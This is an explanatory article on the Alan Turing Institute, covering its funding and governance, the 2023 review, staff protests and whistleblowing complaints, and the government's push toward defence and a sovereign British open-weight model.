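# The Alan Turing Institute: the UK's national AI institute, its staff crisis and its turn to defence

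## What is the Alan Turing Institute, who funds it and who governs it?

The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national centre for research in artificial intelligence (AI) and data science. It is a charity based in the British Library in London and named after Alan Turing, the mathematician and wartime code-breaker. Five universities and a government research council set it up in 2015. It had more than 400 staff in 2024-25 and pays for research at universities across the country. Its partners include the Met Office, the drug company Roche and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. About three quarters of its income comes from the state.

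Since 2023 the institute has adopted a new strategy, faced a staff revolt, changed its chief executive and turned towards defence. Its current head, George Williamson, argues that the UK needs AI that no foreign supplier can cut off, as Stan reported in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (2026). By late November 2026 a review had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). Much of the earlier trouble goes back to the founding agreement, which gave every board member a veto, including those from the five universities, which later stopped funding the institute.

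### Origins

In June 2013 the Council for Science and Technology, a group of experts who advise the prime minister, wrote to David Cameron about what it called the "Age of Algorithms". It wanted government, universities and industry to create a national centre for research on algorithms and the use of data science. George Osborne, then Chancellor, announced the institute in the 2014 Budget. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public body that funds much of Britain's research in engineering, physics and computing, was responsible for setting it up. With the help of international reviewers, EPSRC chose five founding universities: Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London (UCL) and Warwick.

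The government put in £42m for the first five years and each of the five founders added £5m. The total was £67m, or a little over £13m a year. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity concerned with engineering safety, gave a further £10m for work on engineering data.

The institute added AI to its original plan in 2017, after a government-commissioned review of the AI industry recommended it, according to The Alan Turing Institute's *Turing 2.0* (2023). Eight more universities joined in 2018: Birmingham, Bristol, Exeter, Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle, Queen Mary and Southampton. They joined as partners, without the same legal status as the founders.

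### Who can tell the institute what to do

The institute is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, which means it has no shareholders. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) lists its six members as the five founding universities and EPSRC. The articles of association and a joint venture agreement among the members set out how the institute operates.

EPSRC is therefore both a member of the institute and its main funder. It is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most government research money. UKRI answers to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy. Core funding passes from DSIT through UKRI and EPSRC to the institute.

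A board of trustees, rather than the funders, governs the institute. The board sets the strategy, approves the budget and hires the chief executive, and its legal duty is to the charity's object, "the furtherance of education for the public benefit" in the data sciences. EPSRC votes as a member on a limited set of reserved matters and can attach conditions to its grant. Ministers have no seat on the board and no formal power to instruct the trustees. They can influence the funding, but that is an imprecise way to get a charity to drop one research programme and take up another.

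EPSRC, which funds the institute, has close ties to its board but does not control it. Kedar Pandya, an executive director at EPSRC, advised the panel that reviewed the institute in 2023, and the panel addressed its funding advice to him. The 2024-25 annual report lists him as an advisory member of the institute's board, but not a trustee.

### The money

Core funding pays for the executive, rent, IT, legal and personnel costs, and part of the research. After the first five-year grants ended, this funding came in short instalments. EPSRC awarded £10m for just one year, 2021-22, and by 2023 the core grant was £15m a year.

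The Chancellor's 2024 Spring Budget then promised £100m for work on health, the environment and defence, according to UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The grant covers five years, from April 2024 to March 2029, in instalments of £18m, £19m, £20m, £21m and £22m, according to the Alan Turing Institute. Some reports have wrongly given the £100m as a yearly sum, which would be about twice the institute's entire income.

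That income was £49.0m in the year to March 2025. Research councils supplied £22.7m of it, nearly all from EPSRC. Research partners such as Roche, Accenture and the Gates Foundation supplied £9.5m. Another £14.4m came through a trading subsidiary, Turing Innovations Limited, which houses the defence and security programme. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* shows the public share more clearly because it separates government grants from government contracts. The last column adds the two together.

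| Year to March | Total income | Government grants | Government contracts | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £37.27m | £18.95m | £2.86m | 59% |
| 2022 | £51.07m | £34.97m | £2.67m | 74% |
| 2023 | £52.45m | £32.13m | £5.63m | 72% |
| 2024 | £45.04m | £21.87m | £9.02m | 69% |
| 2025 | £48.97m | £24.16m | £12.94m | 76% |

Grants have fallen by nearly a third from their peak in 2022, while contracts have more than quadrupled since 2021. Most of that growth probably came from defence and security work, since income from trading rose along with it. If so, the institute was turning to defence customers well before ministers told it to.

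It was also spending more than it earned. Expenditure in 2024-25 was £58.1m, and the institute covered the £9.2m gap from reserves. It employed 433 people on average, against 438 the year before. A quarter of its spending, £14.6m, went on grants to other institutions. Other universities have often complained of a closed club. The five founders together received about £3.7m of the grants, a quarter of the total, and the largest single recipient was Exeter.

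### Turing 2.0

In March 2023 the institute published a new strategy, Turing 2.0. Its three goals are research applied to national and global problems, training in data science and AI skills, and a better-informed public debate. The important change was in research, where the institute would move from a very broad portfolio to three "grand challenges": defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health. The institute also promised a new network that any eligible UK university could join with few barriers.

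In defence, the institute's researchers are building a tool that imitates the control systems of a power grid or water plant to reveal what malicious software was written to do. The institute also supported a Cambridge team behind Aardvark, a single AI model that replaces every step of conventional weather forecasting and runs on a desktop computer. Its health programme builds "digital twins" of patients' hearts, computer replicas on which doctors could one day test treatments. Researchers have made more than 3,800 of them to study how the heart's electrical properties vary with age, sex and obesity.

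To narrow its focus, the institute reviewed over 100 projects in 2024-25 and closed, spun out or completed 78 of them. Redundancies followed. Jean Innes, then chief executive, wrote in the annual report that the decisions were no reflection on the quality of the work.

### The review of 2023

UKRI reviews every institute it funds. To review the Alan Turing Institute, EPSRC convened an independent panel led by Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, with six other outside members. Between May and December 2023, the panel read the institute's documents and interviewed about 60 people, including staff, industrial partners, civil servants and foreign researchers. UKRI's auditors examined governance and grant spending in parallel. The result was EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024).

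More than half of the interviewees had a role at the institute, and two of the panel's members worked for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, one of the institute's partners. If these ties biased the panel at all, they presumably biased it in the institute's favour, so its criticisms deserve some weight.

The panel found that people disagreed about what a "national institute" was. It declined to give a full definition, but it named four features that it considered essential:

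1. It brings together the best people and organisations from the whole of the UK's AI field, without favouring particular partners.
2. It is independent and impartial, with a board on which no member holds a veto.
3. It represents the UK abroad and deals with foreign researchers and governments.
4. It has a defined role towards government, so that everyone knows whether it gives advice, carries out commissioned research or does both, and it keeps a clear register of interests.

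The institute's record against these was mixed. Foreign interviewees thought highly of it, and several overseas and industrial partners likened it to a "one-stop shop" for reaching British academics. British interviewees were less sure that it could speak for them. Some departments trusted its advice, while others found it too slow to be useful. Some academics complained that it competed with universities for grants and did work that a single university could have done. The panel also heard that no single university could have done this work, and it did not choose between the two views.

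The panel praised the institute's research, especially Project Bluebird, a partnership with the air traffic control company NATS. It credited the project with delivering the world's first AI system able to control a section of airspace in live trials. That was premature, because two years later the Alan Turing Institute still described this as an ambition and referred to "live shadow trials", in which a system works alongside human controllers without taking over from them. The panel also singled out Living with Machines, in which historians and data scientists used digitised archives to study how mechanisation changed British life. The two projects have almost nothing in common, which indicates how broad the portfolio had become. The panel also praised the institute's research software engineers and its security policy centre, CETaS.

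The panel's concerns fell into five areas: governance, carrying out the strategy, relations with the rest of the AI field, financial management, and operational effectiveness. On strategy, the panel liked the direction of Turing 2.0 but could not find out which existing work would stop or what results to expect. On relations with others, it found no clear plan for partnerships and no obvious way for newcomers to get involved. On operational effectiveness, its main complaint was that neither the institute nor its funders had settled how far the institute should do research itself and how far it should bring other people together.

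The financial findings were the most damaging. The panel struggled to tell from the documents how the institute had used its core funding, and it received no financial projections for the next five years. UKRI's auditors gave only "limited assurance" on grant spending. Staff did not fill in timesheets consistently, so the institute could not show that the salaries it charged to UKRI projects matched the hours worked. The auditors also objected to the institute's flat rate for overheads and to its recording of core spending on a cash basis. However, EPSRC had agreed to the flat rate as a temporary measure and had issued the guidance that led to the cash-basis recording. The panel also blamed the funder for awarding core funding one year at a time, which had made long-term planning nearly impossible.

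Its verdict was that public funding should continue for another five years, at no less than £15m a year, provided that the institute met four conditions:

- a revised governance structure, by the end of 2024
- a clear account of what Turing 2.0 would involve and achieve, by March 2024
- a business plan for carrying it out, with milestones and a list of activities to drop, by March 2024
- a five-year financial plan, by March 2024

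The institute and EPSRC both accepted this. Innes welcomed the panel's confidence in the research, called governance the most important condition, and said the institute had already rewritten its constitution. Pandya, for EPSRC, said a plan was in place and promised a funding model that would give the institute more certainty.

### Undoing the founders' veto

Under the 2015 agreement, each founding university appointed its own trustee. The board took part in operational decisions, and any member could block them. The panel found that this made change slow and gave the founders' views too much weight. Universities outside the group concluded that the institute was not for them. The arrangement had made some sense while the founders contributed core funding, but they no longer did by 2023, and the panel thought the arrangement was hard to justify. It credited the founders with an "immense contribution"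 to the early years, but advised EPSRC not to use the same model for another institute without understanding the implications.

New articles and a new joint venture agreement took effect on 8 February 2024, before EPSRC released the £100m grant. Founders can now only nominate trustees, and the board decides whom to appoint. The board must have at least as many independent trustees as founders' nominees, and the chair, who is an independent trustee, has the casting vote. The board can remove a chair by simple majority.

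The first two trustees appointed through the new process, Jane Hillston for Edinburgh and Anne Trefethen for Oxford, joined in November 2024. The independent trustees reached parity only in June 2025, when Sally Radwan was appointed. The five founding universities are still the only ones with membership and a guaranteed place on the board. In its 2026 midterm review, UKRI again asked for stronger governance and wider representation of stakeholders among the trustees, as its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* records.

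## Why did the staff revolt, and what came of their complaints?

Between March 2024 and August 2025, staff at the institute sent two letters of protest to its leaders and made complaints to UKRI and to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They first objected to the lack of women in senior posts and eventually accused the leadership of misusing public money. The Commission closed its case in March 2026 with formal advice to the trustees, which neither establishes nor rules out wrongdoing. The chief executive had already left by then, and the chair left within weeks.

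### Four appointments

In February 2024 the institute appointed four directors, all men, to carry out Turing 2.0, its narrower new strategy. Marc Deisenroth came from UCL to lead the environmental work, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints directors to tackle societal issues* (2024). The other three directors took on health, defence and national security, and fundamental research. In March more than 180 people signed a letter about the all-male appointments to Jean Innes, the chief executive, and to the chief operating officer and the chief scientist.

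The letter's signatories praised the four men but said they were worried about the institute's wider approach to diversity, especially in scientific leadership. They asked how the institute encouraged applications from under-represented groups, and how many women had reached the shortlists. The leadership group they described had 13 men and six women, while women made up 47% of the workforce, according to Personnel Today's *Alan Turing Institute employees question commitment to diversity*. Innes replied that the institute appointed people on merit, through "free and fair competition", and that she welcomed a conversation about what more it could do.

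Four appointments are too few to show bias, because a fair process would pick four men about 40% of the time if four in five qualified candidates were men. Figures for the shortlists would have been much better evidence, but Innes gave none in the reply that Personnel Today quoted.

### Redundancies and a letter of no confidence

In October 2024 the institute began a redundancy consultation that affected about 140 of its 440 staff. British employers must hold one before making 20 or more staff redundant at one site within 90 days, so the 140 were at risk but had not yet lost their jobs. Average staff numbers barely fell in the year to March 2025, so few of the 140 had probably left by then, although an annual average would hide a drop in the last months.

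In December, 93 employees, about a fifth of the workforce, wrote to the board to say they had no confidence in the executive leadership and to ask it to intervene. BusinessCloud reported that their complaints covered governance, transparency, diversity, strategic direction and the coming redundancies. They also described a collapse of trust in the leadership, and rising stress and burnout. Press reports at the time mentioned an internal review with similar findings.

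About half as many people signed this letter as the one in March. Discontent may not have fallen by as much, because it takes more nerve to declare no confidence in managers while they are deciding whose jobs to cut.

Innes argued that the institute, founded for data science, needed to modernise after huge recent advances in AI, according to Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*, which summarised an April 2025 press report. The institute planned to close or hand over almost a quarter of its 101 projects. (The annual report's figure of 78 is larger partly because it includes projects that had simply finished.) Staff called the process abrupt and poorly communicated, and thought it broke with the institute's founding principles.

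By August 2025 the institute had told around 50 people that their jobs were at risk, according to Guardian reports cited in Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Managers warned that more would leave through redundancy or because the institute would not renew their contracts.

### The complaint to UKRI

Some staff had already complained outside the institute. UKRI received an anonymous whistleblowing complaint, apparently in December 2024. A House of Lords question gave that date for concerns staff had raised with EPSRC, which is part of UKRI. They were about openness over the institute's finances, its duty of care and the protection of staff who spoke up.

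Lord Vallance, the science minister, said in September 2025 that UKRI had sent the complaint to the institute's own whistleblowing team instead of investigating it, on the grounds that the institute is an independent organisation and handles complaints about itself. He said UKRI later received a response to "an independent review of that complaint" (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). The institute told Civil Society that the investigation had found no concerns.

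UKRI was right that it does not employ the institute's staff and could not settle a dispute about how managers treated them. But much of the institute's money came from UKRI, whose auditors had already raised doubts in 2023 about how the institute accounted for it. UKRI could have looked into the financial part of the complaint itself and left the rest to the institute. Instead it gave the whole complaint to the institute, which the complainants had chosen to bypass.

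### The complaint to the Charity Commission

In August 2025 a group of staff wrote to the Charity Commission. They kept this from the institute because they feared retaliation. A few weeks earlier Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had pressed the institute to concentrate on defence and put its future funding in doubt. The whistleblowers warned that the institute was now at risk of collapse, and made three main allegations.

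Staff accused the leadership of misusing public funds and of a lack of transparency about spending. A charity misuses funds if, for example, it spends a grant on something the grant does not allow. Poor transparency is a separate charge because it can exist without misuse, though it makes misuse harder to detect. Greenberg's *Alan Turing Institute Staff Complain of Toxic Culture and Failures* described the complaint but did not identify any payment that staff thought improper.

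The whistleblowers described a workplace culture "defined by fear and defensiveness" and alleged retaliation. They wrote that they had already raised their concerns with the leadership and that nothing meaningful had followed.

Staff accused the institute of failing to deliver its mission, and pointed to unstable leadership and growing concern among its funders. But the trustees are legally responsible only for the charity's educational purpose, which is so broad that almost any serious research programme would satisfy it. The institute could therefore disappoint as a national centre for AI without its trustees having broken the law.

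Innes and the chair, Doug Gurr, answered in a letter to staff. They acknowledged that recent months had been "challenging", said they believed in "a culture of openness and accountability", and linked to the whistleblowing guidelines. They did not respond directly to the allegations about culture, according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*, but they said they had not seen the complaint. The whistleblowers called the reply "performative".

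### Were staff just defending their own projects?

A few days after the complaint, Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine Works in Progress, argued in UnHerd (2025) that it came from staff who were angry that the institute had cut their projects and put their jobs at risk. Chalmers saw their work, on subjects such as online safety and health inequality, as exactly what Kyle wanted the institute to stop doing, and thought that giving in to them would move the institute even further from what the government wanted.

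The timing partly supports this. The letter of no confidence came two months after the redundancy consultation began, and the complaint to the Commission came as about 50 people faced losing their jobs. Disagreement about strategy was also hard to separate from self-interest. One employee told Times Higher Education that a single focus was "too narrow" for a national institute (*UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025). That view is reasonable, but it also served the interests of staff outside defence. The leadership allegedly told a staff meeting in September 2025 that ministers had no interest in digital society and policy, which left researchers in those fields with little to hope for.

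Chalmers's explanation does not account for the diversity letter, which staff sent seven months before the redundancy consultation and which had almost twice as many signatures as the letter of no confidence. It also only partly explains the distrust of the leadership. The cuts surely made that distrust worse, but the outside panel that reviewed the institute in 2023 had no projects to protect and also criticised its governance and financial planning. Chalmers also warned that the institute could lose "disillusioned" defence and security specialists. Ministers wanted more of their work, so if they were unhappy too, the discontent went beyond people whose projects had closed.

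The whistleblowers were anonymous, so Chalmers could only infer their motives. Bad motives would not make the allegations false. Someone about to lose a job may have a grudge and also know a lot about how the place is run. Since 2013, British law has protected whistleblowers who reasonably believe they are acting in the public interest, even if they also have something to gain.

### Gurr's "no substance"

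In October 2025 Gurr told the BBC, in *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*, that all the concerns staff had raised had been "independently investigated" and that there was "no substance" to them. He did not name the investigator. He sympathised with staff who had found the changes hard, but did not apologise, and he described the institute as "match fit". The whistleblowers, who still worked there, said "It is the same words under a new heading" and thought that nothing had changed.

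It is unclear which investigation Gurr meant. The institute had previously described an independent investigation of the complaint to UKRI, which was made months before the complaint to the Commission. Gurr had not seen the later complaint in August, and the Commission's case was still open in October. There may have been a second investigation between August and October, or the complaints may have overlapped enough for the first investigation to cover both.

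Even a careful investigator would have had trouble with an anonymous complaint, because people who fear for their jobs may not come forward as witnesses, and retaliation is hard to prove without them. "No substance" could mean that the investigator found the claims false, or that there was too little evidence to support them. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the investigator's report.

### What the Commission's advice means

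The Commission first assessed whether the complaint was a matter for it. Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers* reported that the Commission stressed at the time that it had not opened a statutory inquiry. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported that it had opened a regulatory compliance case by early September. This is a less formal way of looking into a charity's problems. In March 2026 the Commission gave the trustees formal regulatory advice and guidance, and closed the case without a statutory inquiry.

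The Charities Act 2011 allows the Commission to advise a particular charity on how to run itself. This advice is not an order and carries no penalty. The Commission can go further and issue an official warning if it considers that trustees have breached their duties or mismanaged the charity. It can also open a statutory inquiry, which gives it powers such as suspending trustees or appointing a manager to run the charity. It normally publishes a report when the inquiry ends.

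The Charity Commission's formal advice still matters, because trustees who ignore it cannot later claim they did not know what the Commission expected, and the Commission may hold their inaction against them. When it closed a safeguarding case at another charity in a similar way, it warned that any further failings would be "a matter of significant concern".

The outcome therefore does not establish whether the institute's leaders misused money or punished staff for speaking up. The Commission presumably gave formal advice because it saw something to improve, but that could have been anything from a serious weakness in oversight to a poorly drafted policy. The Commission also does not rule on employment disputes, so staff who believed that managers had retaliated against them would have had to go to an employment tribunal.

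There is better evidence for the third allegation, that the institute was failing to deliver. In its midterm review of April 2026, UKRI found "clear evidence of scientific excellence", but judged that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". It also told the institute to reinstate external scientific advice and scrutiny. The whistleblowers were therefore at least partly right on this point, although poor value for money is a much milder charge than misuse. As a remedy, UKRI recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, which the whistleblowers may not have liked.

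### Who left

The chief technology officer left in May 2025. Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, who had together led the institute's public policy programme, left in July. By October, the BBC had counted three senior directors among the departures. It is unclear how many of them left in protest.

Innes announced her resignation on 4 September 2025. She said the reorganisation was nearly complete and it was "the right time for new leadership", according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). Gurr thanked her for focusing the institute's priorities. Both the whistleblowers and Kyle, whose department ultimately provided most of the money, had wanted new leaders. The staff's complaints may therefore have hastened her departure, but it is hard to say by how much.

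Some staff thought Innes's resignation was not enough. "Jean's sudden resignation alone won't fix the Turing," one told Times Higher Education, pointing out that some trustees and executives had been in post for years before she arrived. Mark Girolami, the chief scientist, became interim chief executive. He was one of the three people to whom staff had addressed the diversity letter in 2024.

In October 2025, Gurr gave the BBC no sign that he would consider resigning if the Commission found problems. On 1 April 2026, the institute announced that he was leaving to chair the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition law. The Commission had closed its case the month before, and UKRI published its midterm review the next day. Gurr had been the authority's interim chair since January 2025, so his departure may have been unrelated to the complaints. Vanessa Lawrence, the institute's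 co-deputy chair, became its interim chair.

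## Why did the government push the institute towards defence, and what has changed?

The government was funding defence research at the institute well before July 2025. That month Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, and asked for defence to come first. Since then the institute has hired a chief executive with a background in intelligence, made "national resilience" its main focus and proposed a British language model. It has kept some environmental work, but the future of its health research is much less clear.

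### Kyle's letter

Kyle wanted the institute to "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*). Sovereign capabilities are technologies a country can use and control without depending on a foreign government or company. He also wanted executives with a "relevant background and sector knowledge" to lead the change. Work outside defence "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*).

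Kyle wrote in the letter that the institute should keep receiving the funding it needed to carry out its reforms and deliver Turing 2.0, its 2023 strategy. The government would hold its defence and security research funding at the current level for three years, place more of its own defence and security staff at the institute, and supply new research problems. But Kyle also warned that the government could review the institute's longer-term funding as early as 2026. Some staff later alleged that he had threatened to withdraw funding unless the institute did more defence research. This was roughly right about the next grant, but Kyle had not threatened to withdraw the current one.

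Under the offer, the institute could hardly deliver Turing 2.0 in full while reorienting everything outside defence, because Turing 2.0 also covered health and the environment. Defence funding would stay level, so any large expansion of defence work would have to draw on the core grant or on new customers.

Kyle seems to have written only once. Lord Vallance, the science minister, mentioned a single letter, sent in July, in his answer to a Lords question in September 2025 (recorded by Parallel Parliament).

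Kyle's stated reason was that stronger British AI was "critical" to national security, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. The timing also mattered, because in February 2025 the prime minister had promised to raise defence spending to 2.5% of GDP by 2027, and in June a strategic defence review had called for much greater use of AI and autonomous systems in the armed forces. The institute already had a defence programme and got most of its income from public funds.

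### How much power did he have?

Kyle acknowledged in the letter that the institute was independent. He could not instruct its trustees or, as Alex Chalmers pointed out in UnHerd, choose its chief executive or chair.

The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 gives ministers some control over EPSRC's parent body, UKRI, by letting them attach conditions to its grant and give it directions about money. When they use these powers, they must have regard to the Haldane principle, which holds that decisions on individual research proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. Ministers can therefore favour defence as a field much more easily than they can cancel a project on heart disease.

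Charity law sets another limit, because the trustees must serve the institute's educational purpose even if a minister would prefer otherwise. In McGovern v Attorney-General (1981), the High Court said that research is ordinarily charitable only if its subject is useful, the knowledge will be shared and the public benefits. Secret research is hard to reconcile with sharing knowledge, which may be one reason the institute runs its defence programme through a trading subsidiary, though tax and liability are also common reasons for using one.

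In practice Kyle did not need to give an order. The trustees could have refused him, but they would then have had to plan for the years after March 2029, when the £100m grant ends, without knowing whether they would get another.

On 15 August 2025 Gurr and Innes agreed to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, though defence would not be the institute's sole focus, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). They also promised innovation on a scale that individual universities could not manage.

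### The case for the change

The institute agreed with Kyle's supporters that it did too many things. Its 2024-25 annual report said the "crucial lesson" of its first ten years was the need to focus on fewer projects that could offer "unique capabilities, scale and impact". By March 2025, three months before Kyle wrote, it had decided what to do with its 78 unwanted or finished projects.

He was therefore not responsible for those closures. In August The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov’s defence, security and sovereignty* reported that a "significant" number of projects would end or leave the institute as it aligned itself with the government. Many of these projects were probably among the 78.

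A more serious charge was that the institute had missed the most important development in AI. In June 2023 Tony Blair and William Hague wrote that it had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge", according to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation new national AI laboratory*. They wanted to wind down its functions and fund a new laboratory, Sentinel, which would test advanced AI and learn to control it. The essay *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025) repeated the charge, though not really independently, since it quoted a report from Blair's own think tank. That report said official advisers had overlooked transformers, the design behind today's language models, until ChatGPT was in the headlines.

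The charge is largely fair, although the government's other advisers share some of the blame. The institute took on AI only in 2017, the year researchers at Google published the transformer, and its early budget could not have paid for a rival to the big laboratories. But that only partly excuses it, because an academic group could contribute to modern AI without a big company's budget. Transformers rely on a technique called attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced for machine translation in 2014, working largely at the University of Montreal.

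The 2023 review for EPSRC did praise the institute's research and credit it with helping Britain's reputation in AI. But that praise was for applied science and does not address the complaint about language models.

Kyle also wanted the institute to do research that neither industry nor individual universities could or would do. Defence research fits that description fairly well. It often requires classified data, cleared staff and secure premises, which most university departments lack, and some of it has only one customer. By contrast, a university hospital and an engineering department can study the heart together without a national institute, although one might help them share data and software.

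Some critics thought Kyle was asking for too little. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, argued in July 2025 that the government should have the institute "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). The think tank doubted that the institute could play a "credible role" in national security, or in AI more generally, without a complete overhaul of leadership and governance. Chalmers saw a good case for a well-funded defence technology institute, free of Whitehall's bureaucracy, working on autonomous drones, electronic warfare and sensors, but he thought the Turing was unlikely to become one.

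Most of this evidence supports narrowing the institute's focus, but much less of it supports choosing defence. Ministers could have used the same complaints to argue for specialising in health, where the NHS holds patient records that few countries can match. The case for defence also depends on believing that the security need is more urgent, or that Britain cannot safely buy what it needs from abroad.

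### The case against

Lib Dem Voice's *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D* objected that if ministers wanted a defence AI institute, they should have created or funded one. The article argued that merging defence and civil work would dilute civil research, and that security projects need specialist oversight that a general research institute is not designed to provide. It also pointed out that specialist bodies already existed, including the Defence Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, which the institute runs with the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies.

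That example supports both sides. It shows that the institute could do defence research without giving up everything else, and that the government would have had to duplicate staff, premises and relationships to start again elsewhere.

The critics have the stronger case on independence. In the 15 months after Kyle's letter, the institute changed its leader, its mission and its public language, each time in the direction he had asked for. Times Higher Education reported in 2025 that people expected the institute to keep taking direction from the government, even as ministers insisted that it was independent. It is harder to say how much independence the institute lost, because the trustees had already made defence one of its three priorities in 2023 under Turing 2.0, and Kyle then gave defence more weight relative to the other two.

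Critics also feared that academics would lose interest, and there are good reasons to expect this. Researchers build careers on publications, and secret work produces few. Much defence research also requires security clearance, which normally takes five years' residence in Britain and so rules out many of the foreign researchers on whom British AI depends. But there is little direct evidence so far. Several senior people left in 2025, but this was during a round of redundancies and a revolt against the management, so the turn to defence may not have been the reason. Figures on applications, or on how many universities still want to work with the institute, would be better evidence.

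### A new programme and a new chief executive

In October 2025 the institute announced that it would develop AI tools to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattack, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025). It also promised more research on AI security, "protective sensing" and assessing strategic threats, and closer work with defence and security bodies at home and abroad.

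Defending a power grid suits an institute with this history better than designing weapons would. Its researchers were already building their tool for studying malicious software aimed at such systems. The results are useful to civilian operators, and academics who would refuse to work on military targeting may be happy to help protect the power supply.

The institute also commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore who had recently commanded the UK's Air and Space Warfare Centre, to advise the board on how the institute could best support the government's aims in defence, national security and intelligence. Crawford's recommendations were due in November 2025, but the institute does not appear to have published them, so outsiders cannot tell how far the board followed them.

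Environmental research continued under a new label. The October programme included "sovereign capability for environmental forecasting", which fits the wording of Kyle's letter and continues work the institute was already doing. The label has some basis, because armed forces, airports and flood agencies all need forecasts, and a country that relied on a foreign company's AI for them could be in trouble if the company withdrew it.

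Health work has had less obvious protection. After Innes announced her resignation in September 2025, Gurr and other leaders reportedly told staff that health and environment work might continue with money from outside government, but later said that the institute needed to focus on the government's priorities. Both could be true if a company or charity paid for the health work, but the programme would then depend on what outside funders want. It is unclear how much of the health work will survive.

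George Williamson became chief executive in May 2026. He had run HM Government Communications Centre, which builds technology for Britain's intelligence services. Williamson had the sort of background Kyle had asked for, though Kyle had no formal part in the choice and had left the department eight months earlier.

### From "not yet satisfactory" to "positive progress"

The month before Williamson arrived, UKRI published a midterm review that set out much of the new chief executive's job. UKRI credited the institute with strong foundations but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKTN's headline, *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026), was harsher than the review itself, which did not condemn the institute as a whole.

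The panel made five recommendations:

- a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core
- stronger governance, and a more open way of deciding which work comes first
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer engagement with the institute's main stakeholders, including seats on the board
- a framework for value for money, agreed with EPSRC

The call for a single mission went beyond the compromise of August 2025, under which defence would grow alongside other work. The last recommendation was that the institute and EPSRC agree on a framework for value for money, so the panel had apparently found the value unsatisfactory before the two sides had settled how to measure it. The panel may still have been right, but this makes later claims of improvement harder to check.

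UKRI said it would help Williamson produce a plan and a set of "critical success factors" by September 2026, and that someone independent would then assess them. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute 'not yet satisfactory'* reported the same timetable. Charlotte Deane, who leads on AI at UKRI, said backing institutions in the national interest also meant being ready to make "difficult changes".

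On 30 November 2026 Times Higher Education reported that a review had found "positive progress" on value for money and that the institute was on the right trajectory. This may well be the promised assessment, since it came two months after the plan was due and its verdict clearly differs from the one in April. However, the magazine called it both a "midterm review", the name UKRI had used for the April exercise, and an "academic review", which could describe several things, so its link to the September plan is not established. The institute could also have made progress on value for money and still fall short of satisfactory.

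The government kept Kyle's policy after he left the job. Liz Kendall replaced him in early September 2025, and two weeks later Vallance told the Lords that the government was still working to deliver the change. The department itself had gone by September 2026, when Giacomelli (2026) wrote about the aftermath in *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty*. By November a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was publishing evaluations of the country's AI supercomputers, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). Over this period the policy's emphasis shifted from defence towards resilience and sovereignty.

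### Why build a British model?

In October 2026 Williamson said the institute's main focus would be "national resilience", ranging from protecting critical systems to detecting disinformation backed by foreign states, Stan reported. Resilience is broader than defence. The government's register of national risks includes pandemics and severe weather, so a resilience mission could include some health and environmental research if the institute wanted.

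Williamson argued that Britain should not depend solely on systems "we can't inspect or control", or that someone else could restrict or switch off. He could point to June 2026, when the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to the most capable models of the American company Anthropic. Before that, when Kyle wrote his letter, the danger that an ally might cut Britain off could still sound theoretical.

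He suggested smaller, nationally owned models that start-ups could use, rather than competing with the leading AI companies, whose budgets the institute cannot match. In November CETaS, the institute's policy centre for technology and security, published a roadmap for a medium-sized British open-weight model, with a first version to be built in late 2027. The institute has been recruiting for the work. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. Once a hospital or ministry has a copy, no supplier can turn it off remotely.

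Foreign open-weight models, which British organisations can already download, cannot be switched off from abroad either, so the fear of being switched off does not alone justify building a British one. The better argument is that a British team would know what data went into the model, could adapt it to official needs, and could keep making new versions if foreign developers stopped publishing theirs. The work would also train people to build such models, and their skills might be worth more than the model itself.

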